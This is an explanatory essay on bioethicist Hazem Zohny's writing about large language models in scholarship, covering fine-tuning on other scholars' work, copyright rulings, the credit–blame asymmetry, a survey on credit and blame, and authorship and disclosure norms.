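# Hazem Zohny on credit, authorship and acknowledgment when scholars write with large language models

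## Zohny's writings on AI and scholarship, and the terms of the debate

Hazem Zohny is a bioethicist at the University of Oxford who has written since January 2023 about how large language models affect academic writing. According to the University of Oxford and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, he studied human enhancement for a PhD in bioethics at the University of Otago in New Zealand between 2014 and 2017, and joined the centre as a research fellow in December 2017. He later became a senior research fellow there, in a joint post with the Department of Psychiatry.

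Scholars who write with large language models face questions about whose writing may go into the model, whether they earn praise for the result, who may appear as an author, and what they must tell readers about the model's part. Zohny's fullest argument concerns the first question. Two texts by his colleagues, neither of which he co-wrote, go further than he does on credit and disclosure. One is a 2023 paper on the credit–blame asymmetry, the claim that using a model makes credit harder to earn but leaves blame as easy to incur as before. The other is a set of 2024 guidelines on acknowledging language models.

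A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes text in response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and the model's output comes to resemble them. A philosopher who fine-tunes a model on her own thirty articles gets a personalized model that drafts in something like her manner. The dispute about permission arises because the procedure works just as well on someone else's articles. Prompting gives the model instructions without changing its weights. Zohny's 2025 experiments all rely on prompting.

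### Credit, accountability, authorship and acknowledgment

Suppose a lead author designs a medical study and writes it up, a statistician analyses the data, and a copyeditor repairs the prose. Credit is the praise or professional recognition a person deserves for good work. All three may deserve some. The statistician might earn it for a clever way of handling missing data, and the copyeditor for making a tangled argument readable. Accountability is the duty to answer for the work by explaining it, correcting it and accepting blame for its faults. If the statistician's code contains a bug, the mistake is the statistician's, but readers will write to the people named on the title page. Authorship is the formal status of being named there, and it carries both credit and accountability. An acknowledgment names help without granting that status.

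Medical journals have a widely used test for authorship, which comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Alser and Waisberg (2023), in *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*, set out its four criteria, all of which an author must meet:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
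2. writing the draft, or making critical revisions to its intellectual substance;
3. approving the finished text before the journal publishes it;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone deals properly with any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The lead author meets the criteria. The copyeditor does not, however many words she changes, because improving sentences does not contribute to the design or the data. The statistician meets the first criterion through her analysis, and she is an author if she also revises the draft, approves the final version and agrees to answer for the paper. If she only hands over her tables, she belongs in the acknowledgments, even though the findings rest on her work. A person can therefore deserve a good deal of credit without being an author, and an author also answers for parts of the paper that earn her no particular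 credit.

An LLM can do some of the work of all three people, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one of their roles. Within three months of ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, Alser and Waisberg could point to two journal articles and two preprints that listed the chatbot as an author. Others have found the copyeditor a better comparison. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics* suggests that authors acknowledge an AI tool's help with editing as they would a copyeditor's. The comparison covers only polishing, because the editor wants text that the tool generated to be put in quotation marks, like words borrowed from a person.

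### The two editorials and the commentary between them

Zohny came to the subject early. *Ethics of generative AI*, an editorial by Zohny, McMillan and King (2023), appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on January 24, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The journal had received and accepted it on January 9. The editorial's correspondence address is John McMillan's at Otago. Zohny was at Oxford, which lists him as host of a philosophy seminar two days after the editorial came out.

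Later that year Zohny cited the editorial for three benefits of LLMs in academic writing. They could save scholars a good deal of time in drafting and editing, widen the chances of authorship for people whose first language is not English, and play devil's advocate by producing counterarguments on the spot during drafting. "Authorship" here means the human scholar's chance to publish, not the naming of the model as an author.

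Under the ICMJE criteria, some of these benefits come closer to authorship than others. Help with English is roughly what a copyeditor gives, and few people think less of a paper's author for having had it. Counterarguments resemble the objections a colleague raises at a seminar. Philosophers routinely acknowledge such objections in a footnote, though a good one may reshape the whole paper. Drafting is the hard case, because the second criterion counts it towards authorship. If a model writes the first draft, the scholar can still satisfy that criterion by revising the draft critically, but the criterion does not specify how much revision is enough. Zohny does not himself present his list in terms of the ICMJE criteria.

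In October 2023 Zohny published "Reimagining Scholarship", a commentary defending the fine-tuning of models on other scholars' publications. He was replying to a paper by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues on AUTOGEN, a set of personalized academic writing models they had built from OpenAI's GPT-3.

Three months later, Zohny published an editorial with two of the people he had criticised. In *Generative AI and medical ethics*, Zohny, Porsdam Mann, Earp and McMillan (2024) review a year of argument and observe that much of the debate has moved from whether LLMs are permissible at work or school to the criteria that should govern their use in particular fields and for particular purposes. They think a blanket ban would be neither possible nor desirable, and that people will have to learn to live with LLMs and to identify and reduce the risks.

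For scholarly writing, this position rules out only a complete ban on authors' use of models. A journal editor who fully accepted it could still require a full log of prompts, a single line in the acknowledgments, or no disclosure at all. Porsdam Mann and Earp also helped to write both the asymmetry paper and the 2024 guidelines, but Zohny's signing a two-page editorial with them is no evidence that he accepts either.

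### Experiments of 2025

In March 2025 Zohny began running LLMs on the tasks of his own discipline and publishing the output, mostly on Practical Ethics, the Oxford Uehiro blog. These posts contain little direct argument about credit, but they show how he uses LLMs and what he tells readers about it.

In *Bridging the Gaps* (2025), Zohny complains that papers in practical ethics tend to end with vague calls for "future research" and say little that a scientist or an official could act on. As quick evidence, he links to a review, which he labels as AI-generated, of 43 papers from the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. He then gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a fixed template and a paper he had co-authored about using GPT-4 to imitate four styles in which doctors talk to patients. Using the template, Claude was to list the paper's empirical claims, identify those central to the argument, and propose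 hypotheses that could test them. Its report listed four central claims. Claude rated the evidence for three of them as weak or theoretical, and the evidence for the fourth, that patients differ in the style they prefer, as moderate. Zohny found parts of the report "quite brutal" and thought it improved on the paper, whose own calls for research had been scattered and unsystematic.

A second set of instructions had Claude turn the same paper into proposals for British health policy and name bodies to approach, such as NHS England. Zohny cautions that he lacks the policy expertise to verify whether the output is useful. That is fair warning on a blog, but the same material in a journal article would have trouble meeting the fourth ICMJE criterion, since a scholar who cannot judge a passage is poorly placed to answer for it. Zohny suggests working with policy specialists to write better prompts,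 which would also partly solve this problem, but he does not discuss accountability. He mentions academic attribution only near the end, in a short list of matters that these tools might affect.

In his next post, *Dire Wolves and Deep Prompts*, Zohny tests AI on a larger share of a scholar's work. After Colossal Biosciences announced that it had engineered grey wolves with some traits of the extinct dire wolf, he asked Google's Gemini 2.5 to research the ethics of "de-extinction". Within minutes he had a 12,000-word report with 93 references, none of them invented. He then used five more prompts, each matching a stage of an ordinary ethical analysis, to produce a second text of 5,000 words. He writes that if a colleague had sent it to him as a first complete draft, he would have assumed it took weeks of work. He also writes that the ethical theories needed deeper treatment, that the text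 synthesized what was online and added nothing original, and that the report's bibliography included works it never cited.

Zohny therefore predicts that the role of scholars will shift. He expects the scarce skills to be "research taste", the judgment that picks good questions and promising lines of inquiry, and skill in writing prompts and checking output. He worries about junior researchers, who now learn the trade by reviewing literature and drafting manuscripts, and about funders who might pay for computing power in place of people. He expects models to augment ethicists more than replace them. The post does not discuss authorship or disclosure, and Zohny does not argue that scholars should earn credit for taste and checking once models do the drafting, though that view would follow easily from his prediction.

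In *Simulating Ethics*, a solo preprint from May 2025, Zohny turns from drafting to deliberation. He introduces ADEPT, a system in which several LLM "personas", each instructed to represent an ethical theory or an interested party, debate a medical dilemma. The companion post, *Press Replay on Ethics*, describes the test case, a choice among four policies for allocating scarce ventilators during the COVID pandemic. Zohny ran two panels of six personas that differed in only two seats. Both voted four to two for the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis and breaks ties with a weighted lottery, but different personas made up the majority. The nurse persona, for instance, changed its vote once a legal adviser joined the panel.

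Models can now generate a polished, well-cited report for any half-sensible position, and Zohny says he built ADEPT because he fears that such reports will bury ethical debates in noise. The system therefore stores every prompt, reply and vote so that outsiders can trace how a conclusion was reached. This requires more openness than an acknowledgment, which discloses only that a model helped. It does not guarantee accuracy, because the log preserves invented citations along with real ones, and some personas cited studies that do not exist. The post does not mention authorship.

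Zohny raised that subject openly in the summer of 2025, with a series of blog posts written by a model. The introduction, *Practically Prompted* (2025), lists discussion of "expertise, authorship, and human judgment" among its aims, and asks which kinds of collaboration between philosophers and AI might be fruitful and which might be corrosive. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which names Zohny as project lead, the project gave o3, then OpenAI's leading research model, the same prompt each time, with instructions to choose a recent news story and write an ethical analysis of it. The blog published the output unedited, followed by a short and clearly separate human commentary. Four posts appeared between June 30 and August 12, on a miscarriage-risk test, the European Union's code of practice for AI, online age checks in Britain, and live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival.

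The labelling goes well beyond what most journals would ask for. *Practically Prompted #1* (2025) carries a note at the top that the text is the model's work, and it links to the prompt and the raw output. Yet the blog's archive on Practical Ethics lists all four posts under Zohny's name. These facts are consistent if a byline there marks who is responsible for a post and the label marks who or what wrote it. The ICMJE criteria do not allow that division, because they require an author to have drafted or critically revised the text. Zohny does not make this distinction himself, and he does not offer his labelling as a rule for others. His disclosures also cover only the output on display, and he does not state in any of these posts whether a model helped with his own prose.

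In its review of the series, the Uehiro Oxford Institute credits the model with a good sense for morally important news and with quick synthesis in posts of about 650 words. It criticises the model for making ethical arguments without references and for favouring neat three-part frameworks without justifying them. It also objects that many people read commentary for a particular person's view, and an LLM has no life experience behind its opinions. The institute treats whether readers of public ethics want the argument or the author's take on it as an open empirical question, and it reports no reader data that would help settle it.

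## Zohny's case for training models on other scholars' work

### How AUTOGEN worked

Porsdam Mann, Earp and a third bioethicist, Julian Savulescu, built AUTOGEN with two colleagues by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the three bioethicists' own published articles. They trained a separate model on each scholar's work and a fourth on all three collections together. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023) explain in *Large language models, praise, blame, personalisation and co-creation* that the team used only articles on which the scholar was first author and which he had therefore largely written himself.

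Each model drafted introductions from the titles and abstracts of real or hypothetical papers, and the team compared the drafts with the output of unmodified GPT-3. AUTOGEN's drafts were more uneven, but many were better in format, style and overall quality, and some offered fresher ideas. In a 2024 reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, the team calls this evaluation informal and says that performance declined in longer texts. People who grade imitations of their own writing may also mistake familiarity for quality. The test therefore supports only the claim that fine-tuning on a scholar's articles moved an old model noticeably towards that scholar's prose. *Let's Use ChatGPT to Write Our Paper!* (2025), by Krishna Garg and colleagues, later presented a formal benchmark for nearly the same task, writing introductions from titles, abstracts and related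 work.

The makers of AUTOGEN raised several worries about it. Such models might make academic writing less diverse, infringe privacy and intellectual property, make plagiarism and fraud easier, and favour scholars who have already published a lot. Training a model on several people's work also makes it unclear who owns the output. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu add that, despite their own restraint, nothing prevents other users from training a model on whatever articles they like.

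Zohny defends training models on other scholars' work. He distinguishes an impersonator model, which a user fine-tunes on the publications of another, established author, from a bespoke model, which a user fine-tunes on a blend of leading publications on a topic. The fourth AUTOGEN model was also trained on a blend of scholars' work, but all of those scholars had agreed.

### Consent and copyright

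Zohny first points out that copyright does not protect a style of writing or thinking, so a philosopher may publish a book in the precise, step-by-step manner of Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher, without asking permission. This is true of the model's output, but fine-tuning starts with copying whole articles into a training set, and copyright does protect their wording.

Zohny's second argument is about copying. He wrote that training extracts concepts and trends, which copyright does not protect, and that reshuffling other scholars' texts through a model could count as "transformative". In US law, a transformative use gives copied material a new purpose or character, which weighs in favour of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Zohny made this point tentatively and added that nobody yet knew how the law would respond to generative AI.

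American courts have since given his argument a good deal of support. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on suits by authors whose books Anthropic and Meta had used for training. Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Use and AI Training* that both judges found the training highly transformative on the facts before them.

An impersonator model might still fall outside these rulings. In the Anthropic case, no infringing copies reached users, and the judge wrote that "this would be a different case" if they had, according to Hogan Lovells' *Rapid-fire fair use decisions suggest AI training is permissible sometimes*. A model whose last stage of training uses only one person's papers may well repeat some of her sentences. How the scholar obtained the papers also matters, because the same judge held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated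 books, as Jackson Walker's *Federal Courts Find Fair Use in AI Training* explains. Zohny has "publicly available publications" in mind, which avoids the worst of this problem.

Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) reports that the judge said the authors suing Meta might well have won with evidence of "market dilution", the harm to a work's market when a model fills it with competing works. The evidence would look different in academia, because few scholars live off sales of their articles and publishers often hold the copyright. But an impersonator model is meant to write papers much like the ones it learned from, so its papers could still compete with them.

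Competition was the deciding issue in the first US appeal over AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The trial judge found the use not transformative because Ross wanted to build a competing research tool. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The decision does not refute Zohny, because Ross's tool found existing court opinions and wrote nothing. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI suits to test the court's reasoning almost at once. If courts extend that reasoning, a general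 chatbot will be easier to defend than a model that imitates one author in that author's own field.

The ruling also bears on the distinction between ideas and wording, on which Zohny's argument depends. The court held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If copyright protects a one-sentence summary of a legal point, it may also protect a philosopher's terse statement of a thesis.

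None of these rulings settles what scholars owe each other. Fair use is an American doctrine, and Zohny works in Oxford. More importantly, a publisher that holds the copyright can legally license an author's papers for training without the author's consent. Zohny's moral argument is that a model blending many texts does something similar to what writers do when they absorb influences without asking permission. The analogy suits a bespoke model trained on a hundred authors. It is weaker for an impersonator model, since even Parfit's most devoted reader could not write new pages in his style within minutes. Zohny does not discuss whether the model's ability to do this so quickly makes a moral difference.

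In their 2024 reply, Porsdam Mann and colleagues repeat Zohny's copyright argument without disputing it. But when they describe a case of training on someone else's work that they would accept, they add the condition "with permission". They do not defend this condition, which is the clearest difference between their position and his.

### The Matthew effect

The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who already have recognition to gain more. Senior scholars have more articles to train on, so they would get better personalized models and could use them to publish still more. A junior scholar's model would barely be personal because, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain, patterns from the model's general training may dominate its output when someone has written little.

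Zohny replies that junior scholars need not rely on their own articles. If they can train impersonator or bespoke models on the publications of leading figures, they gain the same raw material, which "could largely neutralize" the problem. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call his commentary "remarkable" for reversing several of their worries. They extend his idea to scholars whose impairments have kept them from publishing much. Such a scholar could start with a model trained on an adviser's papers, with permission, and gradually make it her own by adding her writing as she produces it.

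Requiring permission can work against the goal of fairness. A doctoral student with a famous and generous adviser will get permission easily, while a student at a small department with no such contacts may not. Part of the Matthew effect then returns through personal connections. Zohny's version is the more egalitarian of the two because it requires no permission, and this is a better argument for it than he makes himself.

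Even so, training models on other scholars' work equalises only one advantage. Senior scholars can train custom models too, and they keep their reputations, grants and contacts with editors. It also doesn't reduce the pressure to publish. Erler (2023), in *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, expects that scholars could use these tools to produce ever more barely publishable papers, which would leave journals with a growing backlog. He wants editors and hiring committees to reward quality over quantity. Without that change, a junior scholar with an impersonator model might have to write more papers just to remain as competitive as before.

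### Uniform prose and uniform thinking

Porsdam Mann and colleagues feared that models would make scholars write alike. Zohny answers that this might be an improvement. Academic writing exists to spread knowledge, he says, but much of it is notoriously hard to read. He would welcome a uniform, clear and direct style in applied ethics, which aims to clarify concepts and expose conflicts between values. He grants that a distinctive voice matters more outside academia. He also expects readers to use models to rewrite papers in the forms they prefer, such as dialogues or short stories.

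Porsdam Mann and colleagues consider this last suggestion perhaps his most important insight, and they tried it on his own commentary. They used GPT-4 to turn it into flash cards, diagrams and a slide presentation, and Claude 2 to summarise it in one sentence for a five-year-old. According to the summary, Zohny wants the good things, such as clearer writing, "without the bad things like everyone writing the same way." But Zohny had argued that writing the same way might be a good thing, and was trying to dispel the worry that the summary presents as his. One sentence from a 2023 model is little evidence of what current models can do, but it shows how a reader who sees only the recast version could come away with the opposite of the author's view and have no reason to suspect it.

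Zohny's defence concerns style, but Erler thinks uniform thinking is the greater danger. A few companies supply most of the models. If thousands of researchers ask the same model which ethical issues a new technology raises, it may give them all much the same list, shaped by the company's values or by the majority view in its training data. Scholars under pressure to publish have little time to develop their own ideas, so they take the list. If they then publish faster, the pressure grows, and so does the temptation to ask the model again.

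Erler thinks personalized models may not help, because copying how someone reasons is much harder than copying how they write. Bespoke models could make the problem worse. A model trained on the leading publications on a topic will tend to repeat their shared assumptions, and an impersonator model may pass on one scholar's blind spots to a user who has not read widely enough to notice them. Recasting a paper for different readers doesn't solve this either, because every version makes the same argument.

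Near the end of his commentary, Zohny lists "excessive convergence of ideas" and the loss of risky or heterodox research among the possible downsides of automated scholarship, but he does not connect them with his praise of uniform prose. Erler accepts that uniformity can be harmless, for instance if models drew many researchers to a problem of great importance for humanity. Users could also ask a model for neglected topics or challenges to orthodoxy.

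David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, two research ethicists who also commented on AUTOGEN, feared that it would help scholars "repackage" old ideas and so make academic publishing more conservative than it already is. They were mostly worried about "widespread and indiscriminate use". Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that a model which performs best close to its training data may encourage repackaging. Their remedy is co-creation, in which a person directs, checks and revises the output. This can catch errors in a given paper, but it is less suited to addressing the pattern Erler describes, in which the field narrows even though each paper may be careful and sound.

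### Plagiarism and the provenance problem

Zohny thinks the copying of words poses little new difficulty, since journals already use programs such as iThenticate to compare submissions with published text. He is more concerned about "semantic plagiarism", which is rephrasing someone's idea without citation, but he hopes that the technology behind it will also solve it. His example is Jenni.ai, a writing assistant that suggests relevant articles when a user highlights a passage. He thinks future models could recognise an idea from earlier work and cite the source automatically, both while the author writes and during peer review.

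Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, describe a case that tests this hope. Some scholars ask a chatbot for help with a half-formed argument and get back a paragraph that seems to express what they meant. It closely follows a forgotten paper, Smith (1975), which they have never read. They have not tried to deceive anyone and know of no source to cite, but Smith still loses the credit, and disclosing the chatbot would not restore it. The field loses too, because if García found a mistake in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981, somebody will now have to do both again.

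A tool's ability to identify Smith as a source depends partly on how her ideas got into the text. If the scholars pasted her article into the prompt, they need only look at what they supplied. If the model fetched it from a database, the software could in principle keep the link. Identifying her is harder when the ideas come from the model's weights, because no record connects the paragraph to her paper. The model might even have produced the same paragraph if Smith had never written her paper.

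Earp and colleagues nevertheless suggest that scholars use search tools such as Scite and Elicit, which "could surface some hidden intellectual debts." This is close to Zohny's proposal, though they expect less from it. A tool that finds similar papers cannot prove that one of them influenced the model, but such proof is often unnecessary, because a scholar who finds Smith's paper can cite it as a precedent either way. The method fails when the database lacks the paper or ranks it far below better-known work, so it is least useful to the obscure authors who most need it.

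Impersonator and bespoke models fare somewhat better here than general chatbots. Fine-tuning puts the articles into the weights, but the user chose those articles and has a list of them. A user can feasibly check a draft against thirty known papers, but not against ChatGPT's entire training data. Neither Zohny nor Earp and colleagues make this point, and it holds only for the fine-tuning texts, because the underlying general model is still opaque. The user also has less of an excuse, since someone who trains a model on Parfit's papers and then publishes one of his arguments as new can hardly claim not to know the source.

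Earp and colleagues think that in cases like Smith's some of the blame disappears, because a model, unlike a colleague who passes on a half-remembered idea, cannot share the fault. Hosseini and Resnik are stricter in their May 2026 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described in Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026). They agree with Zohny that the theft of ideas is now a bigger concern than the copying of words, and they stress how hard it is to detect. They want definitions of research misconduct to say that a person can commit it while using an AI tool. Hosseini warns that users who skip their own background research and careful review may not realise that the tool's output is plagiarised, and the revised definition would make avoiding this their responsibility. Zohny's citation tools could help them do so, but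 a missed source would still be their fault.

Peer review, the other safeguard Zohny mentions, looks less dependable than it did in 2023. The Prindle Institute (2026) discusses a medical ethics commentary that a journal published with several false citations, which the reviewers and editors apparently did not notice. A false citation is much easier to catch than a missing one, because anyone can look up a reference that is on the page.

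### Rewarding jobs and faster knowledge

Zohny explores in more depth a risk that Porsdam Mann and colleagues only touched on, that scholars might become mere operators of their models, cut off from the creative part of their work. In the milder future he imagines, scholars are pilots and models are copilots, with people setting the course of their disciplines. In the bleaker one, scholars resemble assembly-line workers who monitor prompts written by other models and supervise pieces of a larger work they do not understand.

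He then offers a partial defence of the assembly line. It may be dull for the people on it, but it is efficient and consistent, and in research it might greatly increase productivity and reach. Zohny calls the prospect "deeply unappealing" but still thinks scholars may face a choice between interesting jobs and faster discovery. He even suggests that if scholars find their work less rewarding, this may be a sign that machines are advancing the field better than people did. That inference is weak, because work also becomes less rewarding when a university uses models to cut costs and accepts worse research, an outcome Zohny himself calls a poor trade.

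In 2023 Zohny could leave this question for later, because models of the time could not produce publishable academic writing without substantial human help. That is no longer true. His experiments with Gemini and o3 had already weakened the premise by 2025. O3's post on the miscarriage test for Practical Ethics distinguished testing women after a loss from screening first-time mothers, and argued that screening requires stronger evidence and a different standard of consent. Drawing such distinctions is a large part of ethicists' work. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the two he used.

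The change makes Zohny's trade-off urgent, but it also undermines his assembly-line comparison, because an assembly line needs workers. If models can both write and check the papers, scholars may lose the dull work as well as the interesting work, and the choice is then between faster discovery and having scholars at all. People might stay on to answer for the results, but they could not do that properly without understanding the whole.

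The promised benefit is also uncertain, because more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Porsdam Mann and colleagues leave open whether the productivity gains will become academic progress, and say that if they do not, the added competitive pressure is simply bad. They also note that scholars could use the saved time to work less, perhaps four days a week. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu object that uncritical use of models threatens the quality of the results and leads to the user's "servitude", and they believe co-creation can avoid both problems. Zohny's trade-off arises only if they are wrong and a scholar's close involvement begins to slow the research. This may happen sooner in drug discovery than in ethics, where part of the point is for people to think the questions through themselves.

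## Whether a scholar earns credit for text that a model wrote

### The credit–blame asymmetry

Suppose Anna, a bioethicist, gives an LLM a title and a two-sentence thesis about organ donation, and the model drafts a full paper. She skims the draft, finds it plausible and sends it to a journal, which publishes it. In one version, the paper contains a valuable new argument, while in the other it cites a nonexistent study and a hospital committee relies on the citation.

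Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, defend a view on which Anna deserves little credit for the argument but plenty of blame for the false citation. John McMillan, who had signed Zohny's first editorial earlier that year, is one of the paper's fourteen authors. Zohny is not. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must exert effort, display talent or make a sacrifice to bring it about.
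2. To deserve blame for a bad result, it is enough to have been reckless or negligent, even without intending harm.
3. A person can produce text with an LLM while using little effort or skill, and can still be negligent in publishing it.
4. Therefore, using an LLM makes credit harder to earn but leaves blame as easy to incur as before.

In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2023), John Danaher, another of the authors, quotes a passage as the core of the paper. It says that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit". The wording is slightly misleading, because nothing in the premises raises the bar. Anna needs effort, talent or sacrifice, just as she would if she wrote the text herself. But a good paper can now appear without anyone meeting that standard, so it is weaker evidence that its author did. Anna can still earn credit by working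 hard on another part of the job, such as testing the model's argument against objections.

She might also earn some credit without much work, since under the first premise talent can take the place of effort. If her two-sentence thesis was the brilliant part, she deserves credit for it even if it took her a minute. The "research taste" that Zohny expects to become scarce would count as such a talent, though he does not connect it with credit.

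The claim about blame also needs qualifying, because blame may be easier to incur than before. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that people who vet generated text must check it with extra care, because LLMs cannot assess the quality of the information they use. If they are right, the standard of reasonable care stays the same but requires more checking from Anna than from a colleague who copies references out of her own notes. The invented study is a realistic example. In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which had published both of Zohny's editorials, retracted an article over fake AI-generated references, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026).

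If many people work as Anna does, the result is what Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm call an "achievement gap". They explain in the University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models* that useful work gets done, but people cannot get as much satisfaction or recognition from it as before. Zohny has a similar worry in his assembly line example, although he stresses dull work more than lost recognition.

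*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) puts the point more strongly, saying that users risk "losing on both sides" because they take full responsibility but share credit with the system. That complaint is about how the public and institutions assign credit, whereas the 2023 argument is about what people deserve. If Anna only skimmed the draft, she loses no credit she had earned. The complaint is fair for a scholar who spent two months reworking a draft and whose colleagues still assume the model did everything.

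### An experiment in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether ordinary people judge as the argument predicts. Between July and September 2023 they surveyed people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore, and analysed answers from 1,802 of them. Each participant read one of six stories about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had produced the post with a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, with a model fine-tuned on Robin's own writing, or by hand with information from the internet. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved for the outcome, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

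The researchers had registered in advance their predictions that Robin would get more credit for using a personalized model than a standard one, and that the type of model would have little effect on blame. The table shows the differences in average ratings, in points. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Country (participants) | Credit: standard model vs no model | Credit: personalized vs standard | Blame: standard model vs no model | Blame: personalized vs standard |
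|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (448) | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States (463) | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China (603) | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore (288) | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

The clearest result is that people received less credit for writing with a standard model than for writing unaided. Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the spread of the ratings, ranged from 0.59 in China to 0.96 in the United States. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Singapore has no comparison with unaided writing because a programming error showed that group information about LLMs before they gave their ratings.

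Personalization restored much of the lost credit everywhere except China, where the gain was small and not significant. Earp and colleagues write that Robin got about as much credit with a personalized model as with none. That reading is generous, because credit was 4 to 7 points lower with the personalized model in all three countries where they could compare the two. With roughly 70 to 100 people reading each story, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

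The results on blame fit the theory less well. British participants blamed Robin more for spreading disinformation with a model than without one, by 11 points for a standard model and 13 for a personalized one. The researchers had not expected this, but it fits the idea that a person who relies on an unreliable tool has a greater duty to check. They suggest another explanation, that some participants may have suspected errors or biases in Robin's past writing, which a personalized model would reproduce. This might explain the extra blame in China, which was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology. It explains the British result less well, because participants there blamed Robin nearly as much for using the standard model.

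In every country and condition, participants gave Robin more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one. This gap may not be evidence of the asymmetry. The researchers warn that they measured credit and blame on different scales, so 60 points of one may not equal 60 of the other. People also blame more readily than they praise when no technology is involved. A better test is to compare each story with unaided writing. In the American and Chinese results, help reduced credit but did not significantly change blame, as the theory predicts.

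The ratings cannot settle what Anna deserves, because most people could be wrong about that. They can show whether the first premise reflects how people think. Some participants did explain their low ratings by Robin's lack of effort or creativity, though the researchers did not formally analyse these comments. The ratings are better evidence about recognition, because a reputation consists of what other people think. But a hiring committee judging a journal article may not think like a member of the public judging a blog post. Attitudes may also have shifted since 2023, though probably not by much. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen found only minor change in public views of authorship between surveys in 2017/2018 and 2024/2025.

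A more important gap is that Robin skims the post in every story, so the study did not test whether careful revision would have restored the credit Robin lost by using a standard model.

### Help from a model and help from a person

A scholar who gets a colleague to write most of her paper also puts in little effort, so part of the lost credit may have nothing to do with AI. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues asked 602 people about a writer who gets help with a short novel, varying both the amount of help (low, medium or high) and its source (a person or an AI). The amount of help affected how far participants saw the writer as the novel's author and as responsible for it, but the source did not.

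Participants thought that a human assistant deserved more recognition as an author than an AI that had given the same help. The achievement gap therefore arises because some of the credit that the named author loses when a model does most of the work goes to nobody, whereas a ghostwriter would have received it. Fiction is an imperfect guide to scholarship, however, since readers of a novel care about its phrasing in a way that readers of a clinical trial do not.

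### Personalized models and the digital twin

Participants in the four-country study gave Robin more credit for a post written with a personalized model, and some said this was because the post rested on Robin's own earlier work. A weakness of this reasoning is that the earlier work has already earned recognition. If Anna fine-tuned a model on her thirty articles, and the effort of writing them counted again for every paper the model drafted, she would keep receiving credit for work she finished years ago.

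Nyholm raises a different objection in *Is Academic Enhancement Possible by Means of Generative AI-Based Digital Twins?* (2023), a commentary on the AUTOGEN models. He sets aside the problem of invented facts and imagines a fully competent personalized model. He argues that such a model would be more like a "digital twin coauthor" than a tool, and that its user could not present its output as an improved version of her own work. Scholars wrote in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke during his lifetime, and nobody thinks they enhanced Kripke's work. Nyholm also imagines a scholar with advanced impairments who secretly relies on a personalized model for all her writing. If colleagues kept using the model after her death, it would be odd to say they were enhancing her work, and he does not see why it should be different while she is alive.

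McMillan is more willing to extend a person's authorship. He suggests that if the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges had trained a model and been happy for it to continue writing after his death, his causal connection to the new works might be strong enough to count them as his. But a causal connection is a weak test of credit, because a teacher can deeply influence her students' later books without becoming an author of them.

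*AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* replies that credit should be "in proportion to the quality and degree of co-creation involved". It compares the user to the head of a biomedical laboratory, who edits papers that younger colleagues drafted and signs them as senior author, and to Renaissance masters who took sole credit for work from their studios. It also points out that an AUTOGEN model is not conscious and cannot benefit from credit, so a user who takes all the credit does not cheat the model. That is true, but the user may still mislead a hiring committee and take a job from a rival who wrote every word.

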